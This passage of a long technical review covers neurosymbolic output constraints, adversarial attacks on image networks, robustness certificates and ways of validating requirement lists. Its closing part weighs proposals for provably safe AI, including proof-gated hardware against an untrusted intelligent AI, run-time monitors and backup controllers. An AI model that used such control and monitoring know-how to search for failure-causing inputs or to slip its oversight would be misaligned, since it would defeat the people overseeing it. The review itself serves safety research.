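If the trigger makes the network read a 0, the product is 0 whatever the second number is, so the logic program gives no protection. To get 24, the attacker can force a reading such as 3, but that works only when the second number is 8. No two digits have a product of 13, so DeepProbLog never gives that answer. The ordinary network has no such limit, although its results for 24 and 13 varied a lot between training runs.

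The low figures for 24 and 13 count only how often the attacker got the chosen answer, so DeepProbLog's other answers may still have been wrong. If the trigger makes the network read a 7 as a 3, the product is wrong unless the other number is 0, but it equals 24 only when that number is 8. Corallo and colleagues report that the rules gave only limited protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer.

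In another task, the system does enforce compliance on its final answer. It must name the item of clothing in a picture, given the name of a second item. The rules allow only pairs that suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. DeepProbLog removes every incompatible answer and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. A bag is compatible with nine of the ten possible second items, and the patch made the system answer "bag" in 81.6% of cases. All of those answers were compliant and wrong. The patch succeeded in 99.9% of cases against the ordinary network, and the rules reduced that rate by roughly the share of cases in which they ruled out a bag.

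### Does symbolic knowledge make a network harder to fool?

Rules might still help indirectly if they lead a network to rely on features that are harder to manipulate. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, using Scallop, a programming language in which a logic program computes the answer from a network's predictions and the network is trained through that program. Scallop doesn't guarantee compliance with a list of requirements, so the results are evidence about symbolic knowledge in general, not constrained output layers.

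For each task, they compared a purely neural system with one that combined the same kind of image or sound network with a Scallop program. Attack success is the share of the original accuracy lost to the attack. Attack strength differed between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Scallop can limit how many ways of deriving an answer it considers, and all the results here use the three most likely.

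| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with program | Attack success, neural | Attack success, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Classify small photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
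| Decide whether a line joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

The program clearly helped in the two arithmetic tasks. A purely neural system has to learn addition from examples, and an attacker can exploit flaws in what it learned. The program adds exactly, so the attacker has to make the network misread a digit. In the other tasks, the rules describe features that the network must still recognise, such as the shape and edge of a leaf. In those tasks, the program made little difference or made the system easier to fool.

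The last row shows the largest loss. The two systems were about equally accurate on unaltered images, but the attack reduced the neural system's accuracy to about 21% and that of the system with the program to less than 1%. In this task, the network outputs the locations of dots and which neighbouring points a line connects, and the program works out whether the dots are joined. When Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs, they found that the network had learned a reasoning shortcut. It produced nearly the same pattern of dots and lines for every image and controlled the program's answer by switching a single dot on or off.

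A shortcut like this plausibly makes an attack easier, because the attacker only has to flip one dot. Richards and colleagues treat the shortcut and the vulnerability as closely related. But they had no version of the system that solved this task without a shortcut, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference the shortcut caused. It does show that systems with equal accuracy on ordinary images can differ greatly in robustness.

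The most favourable results come from combining rules with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) does this for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Its network predicts both the sign and attributes such as shape and colour, and a training penalty grows if the attributes don't match the sign. For example, a stop sign should be red and octagonal. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing enforces the rules afterwards.

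The table shows the share of signs the network recognised. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The simple attack alters the image in one step, while the strong one refines the change over several.

| Training | No attack | Simple attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Includes simple attacks | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
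| Includes simple attacks, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| Includes strong attacks | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| Includes strong attacks, with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

The rules alone did not make the network robust, and under the strong attack it did worse with them than without them. An attack that changes the predicted sign can also change the predicted shape and colour, because the network computes all three from the same internal representation.

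The rules helped when combined with adversarial training. In the two rows for training on simple attacks, they added 16 percentage points against the simple attack and about 9 against the strong one. In the last two rows, they appear to add 16 points against the strong attack, but that comparison is less fair because the version without rules is a poor baseline. It recognised only 7.0% of unaltered signs, far fewer than it recognised under attack, so its training had evidently gone wrong. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that the attacked images distorted what it learned about normal ones. Even the best version misread 44% of the signs under the strong attack.

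### Certifying the network and the rules together

Experiments like these show how a system performs against the attacks someone tried. A robustness certificate proves that, for a particular image, no alteration within the limit ε changes the answer.

Existing tools can certify the robustness of a neural network on its own, but that guarantee may not hold for a system that adds a constrained output layer. Suppose again that two digits must add up to 5. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.56 for "2" and 0.44 for "1", and the second 0.55 for "4" and 0.45 for "3". Its raw prediction, "2, 4", breaks the constraint. Of the allowed readings, "2, 3" has a probability of 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.252 and "1, 4" has 0.44 × 0.55 = 0.242, so the layer outputs "2, 3". If a slight alteration to the first image changes its probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46, the raw prediction is still "2, 4", but "1,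 4" now has a probability of 0.253 and "2, 3" has 0.243. The layer therefore outputs "1, 4", and both digits change even though the network's own labels don't.

Manginas and colleagues therefore certify the network and the rules as one system. They turn the rules into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, and attach it to the network's outputs. Existing verification tools can then treat the whole as a single large network.

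Their main method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range that each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, the range that each later number can take. For a driving example, the rules are that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must either brake or accelerate but not both. The circuit computes the probability that the outputs satisfy these rules:

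p = (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake,

where each name stands for the probability that the network gives it. Suppose the alterations can move "car in front" and "red light" anywhere between 0 and 0.1, "accelerate" between 0.8 and 0.9, and "brake" between 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest possible value, according to the intervals, is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.748.

This is lower than the true minimum of p, which is 0.829, because "accelerate" and "brake" always add up to 1 and so can't both be at their minimum. Ignoring this constraint makes the method fast but conservative. Its certificates are correct, but a system it doesn't certify may still be robust.

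Exact bounds take much more computation. The extreme values always occur where every network output is at one end of its range, so finding them can mean checking up to 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. For a sum of five digits with ten outputs each, that is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means that it combines this search with a counting problem at each step. Building the circuit in advance removes the counting problem, but the search over combinations remains.

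Experiments on sums of handwritten digits tested how many correct answers the fast method's caution leaves uncertified. With changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the method certified the correct sum for 90.6% of two-digit examples and 76.7% of five-digit examples. Exact calculation through the rules raised the five-digit figure only to 78.3%. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact calculation didn't finish a single five-digit example in 72 hours. Marabou, a tool that also treats the network exactly, needed 314 seconds per image just for the network that reads one digit.

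The fast method also worked on street images from ROAD-R, with one network that detects red lights and cars and another that chooses the action. It took about 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change per pixel | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, all of these changes are too small for an ordinary image file to record. The attacks on Pascal-VOC used changes of 0.004, four times the size at which the method could no longer certify any street image. The method may have failed to certify images that have no successful attack, so the 0% doesn't mean that every image has one. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to certify would allow much larger changes.

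The certificates for street images also prove less than those for sums. For sums, the method certifies that the correct answer stays on top. For street images, it certifies that p stays above 0.5, so that the outputs remain likely to satisfy the two rules. Suppose an attacker lowers "red light" and "brake" together from 1 to 0 while "accelerate" rises from 0 to 1, with no car in front. If both falling probabilities equal t at each point, then

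p = (1 − t)² + t,

which is 1 at both ends and never falls below 0.75. The certificate could therefore hold for an image of a red light even if an alteration within the limit made the system miss the light and accelerate.

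## What further evidence would show that a compliant system is correct?

To show that a compliant system is correct, engineers need evidence from outside the compliance theorem. They need to show that the requirements describe the right feasible set and, separately, measure how often the predictions match what happens on the road.

### Replaying the list on labelled data

The easiest way to check a list of requirements is to test it against existing human labels, as ROAD-R's creators did to remove requirements that were too strict. This works only if the labels are right. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports that some of ROAD-R's human-made labels violate true requirements, such as the one that a vehicle can't be moving towards the car and away from it at once. Dropping every requirement that a label violates would therefore remove true ones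 and weaken the list. Someone has to look at the image behind each violation and decide whether the requirement or the label is wrong.

### Requirements that hold for an empty reason

Vacuity checks come from model checking, in which a program proves that a design, such as a computer chip's, satisfies a specification in every state the design can reach. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". A design that never sends a request satisfies this specification, but the proof doesn't show how the design handles requests.

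The program detects such cases by replacing part of the specification with something harder to satisfy and repeating the proof. If it replaces "granted" with "false", the new specification holds only when there are no requests. If a design still passes, it satisfied the original specification vacuously.

The same replacement turns "pedestrian → stop" into "pedestrian → false", which means "never report a pedestrian". An engineer can run the system on street images and check whether every output satisfies this stricter rule. If so, the system satisfied the original rule on those images only because it never reported a pedestrian. The check would have revealed the same problem in the digit-reading network that Takemura and Inoue trained with Semantic Loss, which satisfied its rule about upside-down sixes by never reading one as a nine.

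Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, check a specification without any system. They call it inherently vacuous if some part of it could take any value without changing what the whole specification demands. One of their examples, put into words, has two requirements:

busy → a grant eventually follows

not busy → a grant eventually follows

Together they require that a grant always eventually follows, so "busy" has no effect. The author may have written one requirement in a roundabout way, or may have intended something else by the second line. This check suits a constrained output layer because it needs only the list.

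A vacuity warning doesn't always point to a mistake. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that a rule is correct. The rule "(green and clear) → forward" passes because replacing any of its three labels with "true" or "false" changes its meaning, but the rule still lets the car drive through a red light.

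*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a fault that vacuity checks miss. When a test compares two quantities from the same component, a failure in that component can change both together, and the test still passes. The rule "pedestrian → stop" has this fault when one network outputs both labels, because a network that misses a pedestrian will often output "go" as well. To catch the error, engineers must compare the output with something the network didn't produce, such as a human annotator's label for the same image.

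### Breaking the system on purpose

In mutation testing, an engineer makes a small deliberate change to a working system and checks whether the changed system still meets the specification. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. Coverage is the share of the system's parts where such a change violates the specification.

Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a design that gives grants to two users. The specification is that every grant to user 1 is eventually followed by a grant to user 2. User 1 gets a grant in state w₁, and user 2 gets one in states w₂ and w₄.

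| Deliberate change | Does the specification still hold? |
|---|---|
| No grant to user 2 in w₄ | No |
| No grant to user 2 in w₂ | Yes |
| No grant to user 1 in w₁ | Yes, but vacuously |

Removing the grant in w₄ would violate the specification, but removing the one in w₂ would not, because every run through w₂ also passes through w₄, where user 2 gets a grant anyway. Either the grant in w₂ is unnecessary or the specification is missing a requirement, perhaps that both users get equally many grants. Chockler and colleagues caution that coverage is a heuristic and that no single measure of it is definitive.

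Real verified software has had gaps of this kind. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system with a formal proof of correctness. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When other researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the altered system still passed verification.

Silva and colleagues then examined 3,910 small verified programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification next to the code and a solver checks that the two agree. One program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always answers 0 also passes. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program answers 462 instead of 0.

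This program's specification was labelled as strong in its dataset. In a smaller, hand-labelled dataset of 218 programs, Silva and colleagues found 20 wrong labels, 19 of which overrated the specification. Evidently, people can't reliably tell what a specification leaves out by reading it.

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each input. A list of output requirements shouldn't be strong in this sense, because the network would then have nothing to predict. The engineer therefore has to ask whether any output the list allows would do harm.

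Mutation also has to work differently for a constrained output layer. The layer makes every network compliant, even a broken one, so the engineer has to alter the outputs rather than the weights to test the list. *SpecRL* (2026) does this for program specifications, scoring each by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. For the traffic-light rule, we can take the three outputs in which the car waits because the light isn't green or the road isn't clear, and change each to "forward". The rule rejects none of the altered outputs, but its converse rejects all three, so the test reveals the missing requirement. It can't reveal errors of perception, because both rules allow "green, clear, forward" even when the light is red.

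A high score can also mislead, because a list that forbids everything rejects every altered output. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a similar effect when language models wrote specifications for faulty programs. The proof for such a program should fail if the specification is faithful, but it can also fail because the specification is wrong. With more capable models, the proofs failed more often without a proportional increase in faithfulness. Engineers can guard against a list that is too strict by checking that the same list accepts correct outputs.

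### Two drafts of the same list

Two teams can write the list of rules separately and have a solver search for an output that one version allows and the other forbids. Each difference is a concrete case for the teams to settle, such as whether a car may wait at a green light. If the solver finds no difference, the lists are equivalent, though both may contain the same mistake.

Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of overlooking a requirement. If the oversights are independent, both teams miss it 1% of the time. If the second team misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because both learned from the same manual, both miss it 5% of the time.

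Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, found the same mistake repeated across specifications written by a language model. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to answer −1 if there is none. Of 30 attempts, 5 were correct and 8 made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so a vote among them would have chosen the mistaken version.

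Their remedy is to have the model write each specification in two artificial languages whose building blocks fit together differently, so that it can't copy the structure of one version into the other. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another, judged by test cases. Human teams could plausibly benefit from using different methods too, for example if one team started from traffic law and the other from accident reports.

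Another check is to translate a formula back into English, then translate that English into a new formula and compare the two. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a program did this for all 64 formal requirements for a dialysis machine, and each new formula had the same meaning as the original. This shows that the translation is stable, but a wrong formula could also pass if it were translated into wrong English and then back into the same wrong formula.

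*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) instead compares the formula's English translation with the original requirement. The model that translates the formula isn't given the requirement, so its translation of a faulty formula can't be biased toward the intended meaning. A second model then compares the two English texts. Across four formal languages, this raised average recall by 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points over a single model given both the requirement and the formula. But a formula that faithfully expresses a wrong requirement will still pass.

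### Looking for what is missing

Hazard analysis starts from the harms a team wants to prevent instead of from the list of requirements. The team works backwards from each harm to the outputs that could cause it. The team then asks what would happen if the system gave each output at the wrong time or failed to give it at all.

| Question about "stop" | A situation it might bring to mind |
|---|---|
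| What if it is missing? | Someone pushes a bicycle across the road, far from any crossing |
| What if it is unnecessary? | A plastic bag blows across a fast road, with a lorry close behind |
| What if it comes too late? | A child runs out from behind a parked van |
| What if it ends too early? | A second person follows the first |

The situation in the first row has already led to a death. Giunchiglia and colleagues recount in their manifesto that in 2018 an Uber test vehicle fatally injured a person who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a marked crossing, and that the car took no action to avoid them. A team labelling such a case also has to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or both.

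The second row suggests a new label for a vehicle close behind. The last two rows concern timing, which a list of requirements on a single image can't express, so the team would need a requirement on sequences of outputs or a separate safety mechanism. Hazard analysis can therefore reveal that a requirement is missing or that the list's language is too limited to express it. But it can't show that the team has considered every hazard, and its quality depends on who takes part.

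### Keeping the list right

A list that passes these checks can become wrong later, for instance when a city changes its traffic rules. The manifesto proposes a "pyramid" process in which developers write the requirements first and return to them as they collect data and then design, train, test and deploy the network. If something unexpected happens, they first ask whether the requirements were suitable, then whether the data were representative, and so on through the stages. The later they find a fault, the more work they have to repeat. Giunchiglia and colleagues argue for this process by analogy with ordinary software engineering but don't test it against the usual way of developing networks.

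They suggest that labelling software could show annotators only compliant options, or correct non-compliant labels automatically. This would prevent slips such as labelling a vehicle as both approaching and receding, but it conflicts with the replay check. Labels made this way would always satisfy the list, so a team could not use them to discover that the list is too strict. Under the traffic-light rule, for example, an annotator could not record that a car was waiting at a green light for an ambulance. A team that does this should therefore have people label some images without the list being enforced.

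### How many error-free trials are enough?

Compliance with even a perfect list of requirements is a poor guide to how often a model's predictions are wrong. The manifesto reports an experiment in which several kinds of model predicted people's risk of developing diabetes over periods of one to ten years. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, but neural networks broke this requirement at least once for over 99% of patients. Random forests, a method based on decision trees, broke it least often, for about 20% of patients, but were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

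To measure accuracy, engineers test the system on data that played no part in training and compare its answers with the facts. Suppose it makes an error with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. We can look for the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

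because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without an error. To bound the rate at one in a million, engineers need about 3 million error-free trials.

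The test is still useful after a few errors, but each error raises the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two, so one error in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.16%.

Independent trials are harder to collect than images. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 3 million frames in about 28 hours, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. It is more reasonable to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial. If a test car has 50 encounters an hour, collecting 3 million takes 60,000 hours of driving. ROAD-R has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. If we count each video as one trial, a network that labelled all 22 perfectly could still make an error in up to 13% of similar videos.

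Someone must also know the right answer in each trial. Annotators who overlook one pedestrian in a thousand can't establish an error rate of one in a million. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, the old trials were of a different system, so the count of trials has to start again.

### When the bound fails

The bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test data. Suppose a network never misses a pedestrian in clear weather but misses 8% of them in fog, and 1% of the test encounters are in fog. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 8% = 0.08%. A test of 3,000 encounters would include only about 30 in fog, and the network would have about an 8% chance of making no errors in those 30. If it made none, the engineers would report a bound of 0.1%, which is true for that mix of weather.

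If the company moves the cars to a place where 40% of encounters are in fog, the error rate rises to 0.4 × 8% = 3.2%, or 32 times the bound. The engineers could have noticed this risk by looking at the fog results separately, because under the rule of three, 30 clean trials only bound the error rate in fog at about 10%. But they can do this only for conditions they know about and have recorded.

The dialysis study's result is weak evidence of how the method will perform on new material. After 64 successes and no failures, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* gives a range of 94.3% to 100% for the true success rate, so the failure rate could be up to 5.7%. The same method then failed at the first attempt on 9 of 144 requirements (6.25%) for a different device, a pain-relief pump. Chance could explain such a small excess over 5.7%, but the first bound would not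 have ruled out a larger one.

The bound on the error rate no longer holds when an attacker chooses the inputs. With an error rate of one in a million, a randomly chosen input is very unlikely to cause an error, but an attacker who finds one that does can present it every time, so that the system errs on 100% of the inputs it receives. Robustness certificates address this, but only for particular images and small alterations.

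### A safety argument for a driving system

The table combines these checks for an imaginary car that drives in a city by day. Its engineers want to show that it stops when a person is in the road. The test results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every final output satisfies the list | The compliance theorem | Proof | A non-compliant output, which would mean that the software doesn't match the design in the proof |
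| 2. The list is free of contradictions and implies "pedestrian → stop" | A solver's check | Proof | An allowed output with "pedestrian, go" |
| 3. The list forbids at most 0.1% of correct outputs | 3,000 independent scenes, labelled without the list, all inside the feasible set | Statistics | A higher rate in new scenes |
| 4. The list allows no dangerous combination of labels | Altered outputs, two separate drafts, hazard analysis | Judgement | One allowed combination that would always cause harm |
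| 5. The network misses at most 0.1% of people in the road | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, scored on "pedestrian" as well as "stop" | Statistics | A higher rate in new encounters |
| 6. The roads in use resemble the test roads | Limits on where and when the car drives, and a record of how often the layer changes a raw prediction | Judgement | A jump in corrections, or a kind of scene absent from the tests |
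| 7. No small alteration hides the person in certain test images | Robustness certificates | Proof, for those images only | A successful attack within the certified limit |
| 8. "Stop" brings the car to a halt in time | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Statistics | A stopping distance longer than the engineers assumed |

Scoring row 5 on "pedestrian" detects a network that stops for people because it mistakes them for red lights. Row 6 records the raw predictions because the final outputs would look equally compliant on familiar and unfamiliar roads.

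We can see what the proofs contribute by splitting up the ways in which the car could fail to stop:

P(fails to stop) ≤ P(misses the person) + P(reports the person but outputs "go") + P(doesn't brake in time).

Rows 1 and 2 make the middle term exactly zero, which testing could not do. Row 5 bounds the first term at 0.1%, as long as row 6 holds. At 50 encounters an hour, that bound still permits one missed person every 20 hours of driving. Improving the constrained output layer couldn't reduce this figure, because the only term it controls is already zero. To reduce it, the engineers would need a better network or an independent sensor, and many more trials to show that the change had helped.

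Each of the three statistical claims has a 5% chance of resting on a test that passed by luck, so the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. Rows 4 and 6 have no confidence figure. If the team forgot about ambulances, for example, the sum would omit the harm from blocking one.

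## What does the gap imply for claims that an AI system is provably safe?

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe, not just that its outputs satisfy a list of requirements. Safety depends on what happens after the system gives an output, so a proof of safety needs a mathematical description of the world as well as of the system. That description closes part of the gap between compliance and safety, but the proof still depends on assumptions that the description is accurate.

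### The case for proving safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of the claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, because tests give little protection against an intelligent opponent that searches for inputs that cause failures. A proof covers every input, and no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

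In their plan, every program on powerful hardware would come with a formal proof that it satisfies a specification, and the chips would not run a program without one. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, needs only 300 lines of code. The AI would not write the checker, and people would keep control of the specification, though AI would help them complete it.

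Tegmark and Omohundro support their claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which anything true in every situation that a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow a situation that violates it, and a powerful AI may find that situation.

The argument works for a computer that the axioms describe fully, because the computer has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It is weaker for a car on a road. Any manageable description of the road will allow some things that never happen, such as a person appearing from nowhere just in front of the bumper. We then can't prove from that description that the car never hits anyone, even if that is true of the real car.

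*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, develops a broader and more cautious version. The scheme has three parts. A world model describes what would happen if the AI gave a particular output. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

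Dalrymple and colleagues explain that safety usually concerns how outcomes relate to inputs, but without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. A guarantee such as "pedestrian → stop" is narrower still, because it relates two parts of the same output.

### From outputs to outcomes

A simple world model for the driving example needs only school physics. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The brakes act within 0.5 seconds of the output "stop", and they slow the car by at least 4 metres per second squared. The car then stops within

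13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 31 metres.

Suppose the specification is that the car must not reach a person standing in its path. A verifier can prove that the car meets it whenever the network's output puts the person at least 31 metres ahead. The compliance theorem can't establish this, because "stop" is only a label there.

The model gives a minimum for the braking force, not its exact value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything the real car could do, and perhaps more. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs more than 100 metres to stop, so the proof's conclusion is false on that road even though its mathematics is still valid.

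The table shows what happens to the other questions that an output guarantee leaves open.

| Open question | Where it reappears | What the scheme adds |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after the output "stop"? | World model | A calculation of the consequences |
| Are the requirements right? | Safety specification | Rules about outcomes, which people can judge more easily than rules about labels |
| Does "pedestrian" mean a pedestrian? | Learned concepts in the specification or the model | Nothing, unless someone tests the concepts |
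| How often does the network miss a person? | The model of the sensors and the network | A way to carry a measured error rate through to a risk of collision |
| Can an attacker alter the input? | The attacks that the world model includes | Protection from those attacks, if the verifier finds a proof |

Proposals for provably safe AI help least with grounding, which means connecting the concepts in a specification to the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications by how much safety they would give, and one of the middle levels uses logic for the overall rule and neural networks for grounding. Proofs at that level can therefore be affected by reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rule while using the wrong concepts.

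One partial solution is to write the specification for the whole vehicle, because "the car must not hit a person" doesn't require a formula for which pixels show a person. But the proof still needs evidence from tests of how reliably the network detects people. Two detectors that each miss 0.1% of people would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. The proof would also have to assume this independence, which fog could break by affecting both detectors.

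Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models from level 0 to level 5 and verifiers from level 0 to level 10. The compliance theorem would arguably reach the top of both scales, because it holds whatever the outside world is like (level 5) and its proof is short enough for a person to check (level 10). But high levels for the world model and verifier can't make up for a specification that covers too little, and the car can still drive at a person whom the network has missed.

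A footnote in their paper shows how errors in the world model add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the guarantee is about 96.5% after one hour and about 70% after ten. The true figure may be much higher, since many errors in the model cause no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

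### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would touch down safely, or even that a broken transistor would not stop the program.

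Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model must be accurate and need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. She also rejects Dickson's claim that a proof would need complete data about the initial state of the world, because the model can use ranges for whatever nobody has measured.

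She is right about the initial data. The braking proof holds for every car within its limits, so nobody has to measure each tyre. Her answer to the main objection only partly succeeds, because no proof within the model can show that the real world stays inside the model's limits. Similarly, a list of requirements can't be used to prove that the list is complete. Evidence that a car brakes with a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared has to come from braking tests.

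Wider limits make the model safer to rely on but less useful. If the model allows for ice everywhere, the car must keep a clear distance of more than 100 metres at 50 km/h, which is impossible in a city. If it allows pedestrians to do anything, one could step out a metre ahead, and no moving car would satisfy the specification. The engineers therefore have to rule out some behaviour, even though a real person may behave that way.

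Ammann also replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build one, because engineers can test a written assumption about braking, and a program can monitor for signs that it no longer holds. But as Hatfield-Dodds points out, the argument is only as strong as the evidence for those assumptions.

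A run-time monitor does this watching by comparing what the sensors report with what the world model predicts, and it hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. It would probably detect that the car is slowing less than expected, but it may miss a person whom no sensor has picked up, because the data then look like those from an empty road.

### Guarantees, estimates and time limits

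Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of 0% for complex systems in the physical world, when engineers can offer only estimates. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the 2024 proposal, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm. Ammann's post gives the example of a proof that some component's temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. It also describes weaker proofs, which guarantee that an estimate will approach a correct bound if the computer runs for long enough, though its current distance from that bound may be unknown.

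The reply succeeds for the 2024 proposal but is less convincing as a defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of absolute trust and of things that an AI provably can't do. A proved probability also depends on the probabilities used to derive it. If engineers wrongly assume that the network misses 0.1% of people, the verifier's collision risk will be wrong even though its derivation is valid.

Bridges illustrate both sides of this dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Formal models evidently made bridges much safer, but the lower failure rate comes from counting collapses, and it is still above zero.

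Dickson also objects that any guarantees would last only for short periods. Ammann answers with a design called the black-box simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier proves that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, and if it can't prove this, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

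For a car, this could mean checking several times a second that there is still room to brake. Guarantees that cover only a short time are then enough, as long as the system can always reach a safe state. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. The check also relies on the same sensors as before, so it doesn't help if they miss a person.

### Threats that are hard to model

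The critics are most sceptical about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine design software that produces a biological design only if it is provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower: a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. This is realistic, because the machine could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The guarantee would have the familiar limit that it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would avoid this, but would also block harmless new ones.

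Ammann suggests a test between these two extremes. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and prove that no pair lets the virus in. This avoids the whole-body simulation that Dickson thought necessary. Ammann concedes that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only harm from infecting people, so a virus that destroyed the wheat harvest would pass.

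Human behaviour is even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person. For a chatbot, a realistic set would include bad reactions to almost any sentence, so the verifier could approve almost no outputs.

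Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or other problems that depend on how individuals behave. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson's objection therefore holds for persuasion and misinformation. This research doesn't support a company's claim that its chatbot is "provably safe".

### Large networks and real machines

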